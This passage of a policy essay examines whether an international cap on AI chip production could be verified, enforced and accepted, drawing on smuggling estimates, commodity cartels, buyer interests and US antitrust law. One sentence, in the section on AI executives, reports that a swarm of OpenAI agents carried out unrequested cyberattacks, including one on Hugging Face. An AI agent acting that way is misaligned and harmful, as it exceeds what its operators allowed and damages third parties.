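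Once chips are packaged, inspectors would depend on custody records, which show who has held each chip. Under Belfield's plan, the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip, so each company would have a reason to check its customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how an auditor could trace a chip through contracts, shipping manifests and a data centre's intake records. According to the paper, tracing every chip would not be feasible because many pass through server makers, distributors and resellers in several countries, so the auditor would trace a random sample.

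Samples can be quite small. If a fraction f of all chips is missing, a sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 3 percent of chips are missing, a random sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1 percent are missing, or 6,000 out of six million, the auditor needs to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. Belfield expects random audits to be enough, since a frontier training run takes a lot of chips. But a single missing chip shows only that somebody is diverting chips, and the auditor still has to find the others. Good forgeries would fool an auditor who checked only paperwork.

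Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. American export controls show what can go wrong in practice.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Most of the smuggled chips came from TSMC's ordinary production for Nvidia, so a perfect count of output would have included them without showing that they were going to China.

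Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One started with indictments and news reports, which allege diversions of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sold. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, which is fairly close for such poor data. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumes investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

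A newer estimate is higher. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, or up to 1.5 million GPUs, had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because SemiAnalysis published almost a year after Epoch AI's cut-off date and counted GPUs of any speed.

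Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also found restricted chips passing through South-East Asia, and purchases of such chips by Chinese universities.

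The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to locate finished chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found only about 86,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses and identified substantially all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

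Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed went on getting chips from other Nvidia customers. Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026, and the number of chips diverted to China was still unknown afterwards, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

An inspector could routinely compare what a buyer orders with the buildings and electricity it has. This might have exposed another alleged scheme earlier, in which a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald notes that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

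Developers can also use chips without moving them. Megaspeed rented servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal until the United States restricted large ones in November 2026. Inspectors would therefore need to know both where the chips were and who was using them.

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), recommends checking a chip's location by timing a signal from the chip to a trusted server and back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did.

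Feldgoise's team considers the method good enough to use now, while Barnett and colleagues rate hardware-based location tracking low for readiness. The two groups probably have different opponents in mind. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location by having another device answer for it. Extracting the key would be much easier for a government than for a smuggler.

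A cap would also start with millions of chips whose owners are uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. If authorities tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the cap began.

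### How much cheating could a cap survive?

A price cartel can do well even if its members cheat a little. Take the three chip makers whose joint profit peaks at $1,600 when they sell 40 chips. If they exceed that total by a fraction x, their profit becomes

1,600 × (1 − x²).

Producing 10 percent too much costs the cartel's members only 1 percent of their profit, and producing 20 percent too much costs them 4 percent. They would have to produce 50 percent too much before their profit fell to the $1,200 they earned without a cartel. This may help explain how OPEC has survived decades of broken quotas.

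By this formula, an excess of 3 percent would cost a cartel less than a tenth of 1 percent of its profit. But the chips smuggled into China made up about 3 percent of the world's computing power, roughly as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had in total at the time. A safety cap could therefore fail because of an excess that would barely affect a cartel's profit.

How cheating was noticed and punished would depend on who got the chips. Suppose 600,000 H100-equivalents escape a cap, and any training run of 10^26 operations is dangerous. The table assumes the chips work at half their top speed.

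| Who gets the 600,000 H100-equivalents | Share of each developer | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 developers | 1,000 | About 3 years |
| 60 developers | 10,000 | About 4 months |
| One developer | 600,000 | About 2 days |

The cap could probably survive the leakage to 600 developers, at least for a while. A tenth as many chips would do more damage if one developer had them all, because it could finish the run in 19 days. Larger data centres are also easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

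The table assumes that AI becomes dangerous at a particular amount of training and that each developer works alone, but neither is certain. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. A government that wanted to cheat might therefore scatter its chips to make them harder to find.

The threshold would also fall as algorithms improved. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after about two years 10^25 operations would achieve what 10^26 do now. A developer with 1,000 H100s could then finish a dangerous run in four months instead of three years, and the scattered leakage would no longer be tolerable.

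The danger might instead come from many people misusing AI, or from the total number of AI systems running. Scattered chips would then matter as much as concentrated ones. If the danger rose in proportion to the world's computing power, an extra 3 percent would make it only slightly worse, and a cap could tolerate cheating almost as well as a cartel does.

### Saudi Arabia floods the market

Saudi Arabia cut its own output for four years while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas, then punished them by producing more oil. In the autumn of 1985 it began selling crude under contracts that based the price on what the refined products sold for, which guaranteed refiners a profit. Refiners bought as much as they could, and other producers soon offered similar terms. The price of oil fell from about $30 a barrel in November 1985 to about $10 the following summer.

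The policy hurt Saudi Arabia less than its rivals. Its average output rose from 3.4 million barrels a day in 1985 to 4.9 million in 1986, while the average price halved to about $14. The value of Saudi production fell by a little over a quarter, but a country that sold the same amount in both years lost half its revenue. In December 1986 OPEC agreed on new quotas and a price of $18, but within a few years Kuwait and the Emirates were exceeding their quotas again. Iraq cited this as one of its grievances before it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

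The oil price war made petrol cheaper, but the equivalent punishment under a chip cap would be to make more accelerators, which is the harm the cap was supposed to prevent. If the cap were six million a year, one member secretly made 500,000 extra, and the others responded by returning to the ten million that the world's factories could produce without a cap, the response would add four million accelerators, eight times as many as the violation.

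The threat of a chip war might still deter a government from cheating to get ahead if it expected to lose an open race. But it would have to believe the threat, and the more the other members feared AI, the less they would want to carry it out.

Cutting the cheat's next quota, as the tin agreements allowed, would be safer. A chip cap could take the 500,000 accelerators off the cheat's quota for the following year, or twice that number as a deterrent. This would bring total output back down, but the cheat would have had the extra computing power for a year. A government that had cheated to gain a lead might also ignore the smaller quota, so other members would need a way to enforce it.

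### Withholding machines, parts, memory and customers

Other countries could enforce a smaller quota by withholding what a chip maker needs. Refusing to sell new lithography machines would work slowly, because the old ones would keep running. Withholding spare parts and servicing would work faster, since EUV machines need regular maintenance by specialists. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines.

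Controls on servicing chipmaking tools work only if every supplier country applies them. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found gaps that let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools. The American government drafted a measure to make Japan and the Netherlands match its limits on servicing, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. A cap's members would have to agree on servicing rules before anyone cheated, because a fab could stock up on parts while governments argued.

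Withholding high-bandwidth memory would probably be the fastest punishment. A packaging plant can't finish an accelerator without it, and few companies keep large reserves during a shortage. Losing this supply would hurt Huawei badly today, but much less once CXMT can make enough memory.

Governments could also cut a cheat off from its suppliers or customers. The US Commerce Department did this to Megaspeed and six affiliated entities in November 2026 by adding them to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) questioned whether the listing still made sense. It came about 17 months after Nvidia had reportedly decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. If a hidden developer needed only weeks or months for a dangerous training run, a punishment this slow would serve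 only as a warning to others.

Each country also needs its own law to punish cheating. When Taiwan made its first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers in May 2026, it had to charge them with falsifying documents because the exports were not a crime there, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026).

Governments may hesitate to use even the penalties they have. China is the largest market for chip-making equipment, so a ban on sales there would cost the sellers a lot of money. A researcher said in Export Compliance Daily's *US Seems 'Hesitant' to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks* (2025) that the Trump administration seemed to be avoiding new controls on this equipment that summer for fear of spoiling a trade deal. A large country that cheated on a cap could offer trade concessions in return for leniency.

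The United States would be the hardest country to punish. The Netherlands could in theory refuse to service American fabs, but ASML depends on American light sources and the Dutch depend on American military protection. China could act more freely, and its strongest leverage would be its control of minerals.

### A threat to bring China in

China would have to join a cap before anyone could punish it for breaking one. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a deal that restrains both countries. The obvious things to throttle are chips and the equipment for making them.

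A threat of this kind works by making the alternative to a deal worse. Suppose a cap would give China a fifth of the world's new computing power. Chinese officials would refuse it if they expected to get a third without a deal, but they might accept it if American restrictions would otherwise hold them to a tenth. The threat is serious because China currently depends on foreign chips and machines, but it will weaken as Chinese companies learn to do without them.

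The United States may also use up some of its threats before negotiations begin. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced kind China can still buy. After that, American negotiators could offer to lift the ban but could no longer threaten to impose it. The offer might work just as well if China believed Congress would agree to lift the ban.

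The most serious objection is that China can also restrict supplies that the United States needs. When President Trump raised tariffs in February 2025, China began requiring export licences for five minerals used in weapons, semiconductors and clean energy, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025). It imposed broad restrictions on rare earths later that year. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules that covered even foreign-made chips and chip-making equipment containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce. OODA Loop's *China controls trade chokepoints beyond rare earths. It's squeezing them* describes how China has since extended its controls to other goods that American industries need.

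American companies would have trouble finding other suppliers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees trade with more partners as part of the answer. But Combs (2025), in *Cory Combs Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that production of most of these minerals can't be moved to the United States simply, quickly or cheaply, and that China had significant leverage it hadn't yet used.

Saudi-style retaliation would mean producing more AI chips. If China retaliated by withholding minerals instead, it would not add to the supply of chips, and would reduce it further if fabs were disrupted. This would hurt makers of cars, weapons and electronics, whose complaints might force the American government to back down. China's leverage could also make a deal more durable, because each country would have a way to punish the other.

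Smuggling also weakens the threat. If about a third of China's AI computing power arrived despite export controls, Chinese officials could reasonably expect to evade some of the next restrictions. The new American rules of November 2026 require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which should make evasion harder.

China might also join a cap only to escape trade restrictions. It would then still have a motive to build a secret lead, so inspections and the threat of punishment would have to last as long as the cap. Chinese officials would have reason to distrust the United States, which could keep restricting trade after China had complied. The two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing that the United States would lift some restrictions each time inspectors confirmed that China had kept to its quota.

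## Would the buyers of AI chips support a cap?

Countries that import a commodity have sometimes helped to limit its supply. For years American customs officers turned away coffee from exporters that had used up their quotas, even though this raised coffee prices for Americans. The American government accepted this because it thought it was getting something in return. Oil importers got nothing in return for OPEC's limits on supply, and they spent the 1970s and 1980s finding ways to need less of its oil.

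### Why coffee importers enforced the quotas

The United States joined the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 mainly for political reasons. Coffee prices had been falling for years, and after the Cuban revolution American officials feared that poverty would spread communism in other coffee-growing countries. Americans bought about half of the world's exported coffee, so the agreement could hardly have worked without American support. European countries supported it too, according to the World Bank.

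Each coffee shipment to a member country needed a certificate with stamps on it, and the International Coffee Organization gave each exporting country only enough stamps to cover its quota. Importing members also limited how much they bought from growers outside the agreement, so those growers couldn't just sell more to them. Tin importers voted on the Tin Council but never limited their purchases in this way, and they went on buying tin from Brazil, which was outside the tin agreement.

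Countries that hadn't joined the coffee scheme, including the Soviet Union and its allies, could buy coffee without stamps. Exporters sold their surplus to these countries at a discount, sometimes at half the price, and traders smuggled some of it into member countries with false papers. American officials resented paying more than communist countries did. American roasters also wanted more of the mild beans from Central America, but Brazil wouldn't give up part of its quota to allow this. By 1989 the fear of communism was also fading. The members suspended the quotas that July, and the price of coffee fell by about half within months.

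Viet Nam supplied only a tiny share of the world's coffee in 1989, though the World Bank blames its growth for the collapse. That growth probably does more to explain why nobody managed to bring the quotas back.

Importers' support isn't enough to keep a badly run scheme going. Twelve importing countries joined nine exporters in the wheat agreement of 1933, but it collapsed within a year because monitoring was weak and harvests were large.

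Chip buyers could copy the coffee stamps. Each accelerator would need a certificate showing that it was made under a producer's quota, and American and European data centres could refuse chips without one. This would give the cap some power over producers who never signed it. But it would do little about Huawei, which sells mostly to Chinese companies, because China would be a buyer outside the agreement, as the Soviet Union was in the coffee trade.

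### What oil importers did instead

In late 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and a few other countries, and within months the world price had roughly quadrupled. The next year a group of importing countries founded the International Energy Agency. Its members promised to keep emergency stocks of oil, now at least 90 days' worth of net imports, and to share supplies in a crisis. High prices also made new wells in Alaska and the North Sea profitable. France built nuclear power stations, and the United States set fuel-economy standards for cars. OPEC's share of world oil production fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985.

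Chip buyers could fight a cap in some of the same ways, though stockpiled chips would lose value quickly and new fabs take years to build. Buyers are already trying to depend less on their suppliers. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators partly to avoid Nvidia's prices. If governments announced a cap a year in advance, large customers would presumably buy as many chips as they could before it began.

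### Three kinds of buyer

AI chips have several kinds of buyers, with quite different interests. Cloud companies such as Amazon own most of the chips. AI developers own some and rent many more. People and firms that use AI pay for chips only indirectly. Governments buy some for their armed forces and scientists, but their main role is to decide whether their country joins a cap.

| Buyer | Likely cost of a cap | Possible benefit |
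| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies | Slower growth | Higher rents on chips they already own |
| AI developers | Dearer computing power, fewer experiments | Rivals have to slow down too |
| People and firms that use AI | Higher prices or tighter limits on use | Less danger, more time to adapt |
| Governments | Less economic growth and military capability | Rival governments face the same limit |

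### What the AI executives endorsed

Some leading people at AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who doubted that any company could safely keep expanding at full speed for much longer and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Three days later, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of acting irresponsibly.

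Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with the same kind of access as employees.
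- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

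The other executives agreed to less than the headlines suggested. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in evaluators too (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026).

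Neither Altman's post nor Musk's mentions chips, and none of Amodei's three steps would limit chip production. Amodei came closest to a cap when he cited Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he used the comparison to support an international "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. He considered a speed limit harder to achieve than a ban on obviously dangerous uses or an agreement to test models before release.

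Amodei was more specific in a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for an American law, including a speed limit on self-improvement. The chip policies he supports are restrictions on China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass: the MATCH Act on chip-making machines; the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China; and the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of checking where exported chips are.

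This fits Anthropic's view that a shortage of computing power keeps Chinese developers from catching up. At least one large buyer therefore already supports limits on chips, provided they apply to its foreign rivals and not to itself.

### What the same companies were buying

The companies that called for a slowdown had ordered very large numbers of chips. In the summer of 2025 Musk said xAI's second large data centre in Memphis would start with about 550,000 Nvidia processors. In October Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, in addition to the chips at Amazon's site in Indiana. In November Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for data centres and their chips.

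They placed these orders before September 2026, so the orders don't prove that anyone was insincere. A company could also slow development by waiting longer to train its next model, yet still need more chips every month to run its current one for customers. It could use other chips for safety research. A cap on production would limit all of these uses, including those the executives don't consider dangerous.

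A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its intentions than its statements. Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Neither measure reduces the number of chips Anthropic buys. Its share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't mind a slowdown on this scale, though they might mind a cap on chips much more.

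### Does the public want dearer chips?

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 and found that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Only 8 percent of all adults polled thought it was developing too slowly.

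Asking people whether AI is developing too fast doesn't show what they would give up to slow it. About eight in ten respondents thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But Ortutay and Sanders (2026) point out in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that most also wanted the government to make economic growth a high priority, and about half said the same of technological innovation. A cap could advance some of these aims at the expense of others.

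People also want slower AI for different reasons. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists electricity use, lost jobs, inequality and cyberattacks among them. Someone who objects to a new data centre nearby might well welcome a cap, since fewer new chips would need fewer buildings and less power. A truck driver afraid of losing work to self-driving trucks would benefit less, because even if governments froze chip output at the 2026 level, the total number of chips would keep growing and the software would keep improving.

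Higher chip prices would at least be less visible than higher petrol prices. Suppose chips make up half the cost of an AI subscription that sells for $20 a month. If the price of chips rose by half and the company passed on the whole increase, the subscription would cost $25. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicts that the general trend in prices would quickly outweigh any increase caused by chip regulation. This is plausible for a small increase. If better algorithms each year halve the computing power needed for a task, they would offset a 50 percent rise in chip prices in about seven months, but a tenfold rise would take more than three years to offset. A tight cap could cause a rise that large if demand kept growing.

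Support for a cap might therefore be widespread but weak. Few voters would notice a modest cap, while the companies that buy chips would notice it immediately and have the money to lobby against it.

### What the two governments say

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His main argument was that slowing down would help China. The American public seems less worried about that. In the September poll, slightly under half thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

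Trump sounded less hostile to safety rules in early November, when Reuters reported that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The White House has supported something close to Amodei's embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A government could support safety measures like these and still want as many chips as possible.

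China's public position is also compatible with making more chips. The Chinese account of Trump's November meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). In September, while Trump was rejecting the slowdown, Xi was at a BRICS summit in New Delhi. Hsiao reports that Xi proposed a China-led network for sharing open-source AI with developing economies, which would need chips to run it.

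That offer could weaken a cap led by the United States. India, Brazil and other countries without large chip industries would pay higher prices under a cap, and most of the extra money would go to companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If the buying countries also received few chips, they would have good reason to buy from Huawei. Importers had half the votes in the coffee agreement, and countries that buy chips would probably ask for votes or a guaranteed share of the supply.

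### When would a buyer accept a cap?

A company is more likely to accept a limit that also binds its rivals. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would only change which company leads. Downes (2026) quotes this remark in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

A simple model of competition between two AI companies supports this. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI, and each company's share of that money equals its share of the two companies' chips. If one spends x billion dollars on chips and the other spends y, the first earns

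200 × x/(x + y) − x.

If one company spends $50 billion on chips, the other does best by spending the same, and each earns $50 billion after paying for its chips. If both spent only $25 billion, they would still split the market equally, and each would earn $75 billion. But if only one cut back, its share would fall to a third and it would earn about $42 billion, while its rival's profit would rise to $83 billion. Both companies would gain from an agreement to buy fewer chips, but neither would want to cut back alone.

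A cap on production would have a different effect, because the companies would bid against each other for the permitted chips. If the cap halved supply, each company would still want to spend $50 billion, so the price of a chip would double. Each would get half as many chips as before and make the same $50 billion profit. The money they would have saved by buying fewer chips would all go to the chip makers, unless governments taxed it away. If scarcer computing power also made AI less useful and customers spent only $180 billion, each company's profit would fall to $45 billion.

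The model leaves out a lot, including any competitor outside the cap and differences between companies. But it suggests that AI companies have a commercial reason to prefer limits on training or purchases over a cap on chip output.

Cloud companies might be easier to persuade, because they already own so many chips. Suppose a cloud company has a million older chips, worth $20,000 each. If a cap raised rents and resale prices by half, those chips would be worth $10 billion more. New chips would cost more too, but the company could charge more to rent them out. A developer that rented its chips would just pay more once its contracts ran out. The cloud company might still oppose the cap, because its market value depends on investors expecting it to keep growing quickly.

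Fear of AI could also persuade a company to accept the cost of a cap, but the fear would have to be great if the company cares only about its shareholders. If a company worth $500 billion would lose everything in an AI disaster, a cap that reduced the chance of a disaster by one percentage point would be worth $5 billion to its shareholders. They would refuse the cap if it cost them $10 billion. If the disaster would also cost the rest of the world $50 trillion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $500 billion to everyone else. Companies that care only about their shareholders will therefore support a looser cap than the public should want, or no cap at all.

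Governments have to consider the whole country's losses, so they have more reason than companies to make sacrifices for safety. They also have more reason to worry about a rival that won't. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think better verification could widen the range of possible agreements.

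Others think the United States should move first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. The same group's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This argument works much better for limits on models than for a cap on chips, because if American companies bought fewer chips while China stayed outside the cap, Chinese companies could buy or make more.

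### Would the leaders use a cap against challengers?

The executives who called for a slowdown run companies that might profit from one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay. Karpf's newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. OpenAI did postpone its own share sale until at least 2027, saying it was continuing its safety work. Karpf argues that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself because its moral concerns and financial interests conflict, but doesn't accuse Amodei of lying about the danger.

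Self-interest could explain almost any position on a slowdown, since a leading company might want one to protect its lead and a trailing company might want one to catch up. Karpf thinks Anthropic has been beating OpenAI, yet Altman supported the proposal too. The endorsements alone are therefore weak evidence of motive.

The charge would be stronger against executives who supported a chip cap. Rules for the most advanced models fall first on the companies that make them, but a cap raises costs for everyone who still needs to buy chips. A new company that wanted 100,000 accelerators would pay $4 billion at $40,000 each, or $6 billion if the price rose by half. An established rival that already owned 100,000 would pay nothing extra for them. The new company might not get any, because in a shortage chip makers tend to supply their largest customers and those with long contracts first.

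New York's taxi licences show how owners come to defend a limit on supply. The city restricted the number of licences in 1937, and by 2014 one cost around a million dollars. The owners fought attempts to issue more, and later fought Uber. Unlike licences, AI chips wear out, so their owners' advantage would fade unless they also got most of the new supply.

A cap could reserve some chips for newcomers, or limit how many each buyer could take. The European Union reserved about a tenth of its refrigerant gas quotas for new companies, and hundreds of firms registered to claim a share, many with little experience of the trade. A regulator of AI chips would have to distinguish real newcomers from companies that an established developer had set up to collect a second share.

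## Could chip makers or AI companies agree on limits themselves?

American law would treat an agreement among chip makers to produce fewer chips as a cartel, even if they made it only because they feared AI. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to $100 million, or more if the cartel was very profitable, and its managers face up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times what they lost.

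Courts read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, because taken literally it would ban most business contracts. Even a company that promises its chips to one customer can't sell them to another. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. But when competitors simply agree to fix prices or limit output, courts treat the agreement as illegal without asking why the companies made it, because such agreements so reliably raise prices.

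Informal government approval did not protect American oil companies from antitrust law in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). Small refiners had been selling surplus petrol very cheaply during the Depression, and the big companies agreed to buy it up, much as the Tin Council later bought tin. They argued that they were ending ruinous competition and that federal officials had known about the plan. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions and said that only Congress could give them immunity. American chip makers would also lack immunity if their government only encouraged a cap informally, as Japan's trade ministry did with memory chips in the 1980s.

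### Does a safety motive make a difference?

The Supreme Court considered a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, and that people could die in badly designed buildings.

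The Court didn't decide whether this was true. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that judges may ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition itself is good. Congress had settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. Stevens added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

Chip makers defending a cap would have to argue that they were right to compete less because competition produces more chips, and more chips make AI more dangerous. The engineers made the same kind of argument. Better evidence that AI is dangerous wouldn't help the chip makers, because the Court's objection to that argument didn't depend on the quality of the evidence.

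Companies can still cooperate on safety if they leave prices and output alone. For example, they can usually share information about dangerous behaviour in their models or develop a common test. Courts look at such cooperation carefully because companies have abused it. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with 230 new members. Their votes kept plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code by 394 to 390. The steel companies said plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, but a jury found that they had broken the Sherman Act, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let the verdict stand.

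Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company can also slow down by itself. Most companies would achieve little this way, but TSMC makes almost all of the world's accelerators and could cut world output by a third without speaking to a competitor. American law would probably allow this. EU law is stricter, because it forbids a dominant company to limit production at its customers' expense. TSMC has shown no sign of wanting to cut output, and its shareholders would presumably object.

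### Why American courts won't try OPEC

OPEC's members openly do what the Sherman Act forbids, but they are states. In 1978 the International Association of Machinists, an American trade union, sued OPEC and its 13 members for fixing the price of oil. American law lets people sue foreign states over their commercial activities but not over their acts of government. In 1979 the trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that a country's decision about how much of its own oil to extract is an act of government.

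The union appealed and lost again in 1981, for a different reason. Under the act-of-state doctrine, American courts avoid judging what a foreign government officially does in its own territory, partly because a ruling could interfere with American diplomacy. The appeals court thought ordering oil states to change their production would interfere in this way. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

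Members of Congress have tried since 2000 to change the law with bills known as NOPEC (No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels). These would make it illegal for foreign states to limit oil production together and remove both defences that protected OPEC. Only the US attorney general could sue. The House of Representatives passed a version by 345 votes to 72 in 2007, and a Senate committee approved another by 17 to 4 in 2022, but none has become law. Opponents, including the American oil industry's main lobby group, worry that other countries would retaliate. The bills cover only oil and gas, so they wouldn't affect a treaty on chips.

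Governments that capped chip production would probably have the same protection as OPEC's members, although the trial judge relied partly on each state's right to control its natural resources. Even Taiwan could claim it, because a 1979 American law requires courts to treat Taiwan like a foreign country. But TSMC, Samsung and Nvidia couldn't use the protection for an agreement they made themselves, because it covers only governments.

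Regulators can bring a case against an oil executive for trying to coordinate production, but not against the Saudi oil minister. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Scott Sheffield, the founder of the shale company Pioneer, of trying to coordinate production with OPEC, and barred him from ExxonMobil's board. Sheffield denied the accusation, and the FTC cancelled the ban in 2025 under new leadership.

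### The lawsuit against the AI companies

AI companies now face a suit of this kind over the slowdown their leaders endorsed in September 2026. The suit concerns the pace of AI development, not chip production, but it could show how a court treats competitors who say they are holding back for safety.

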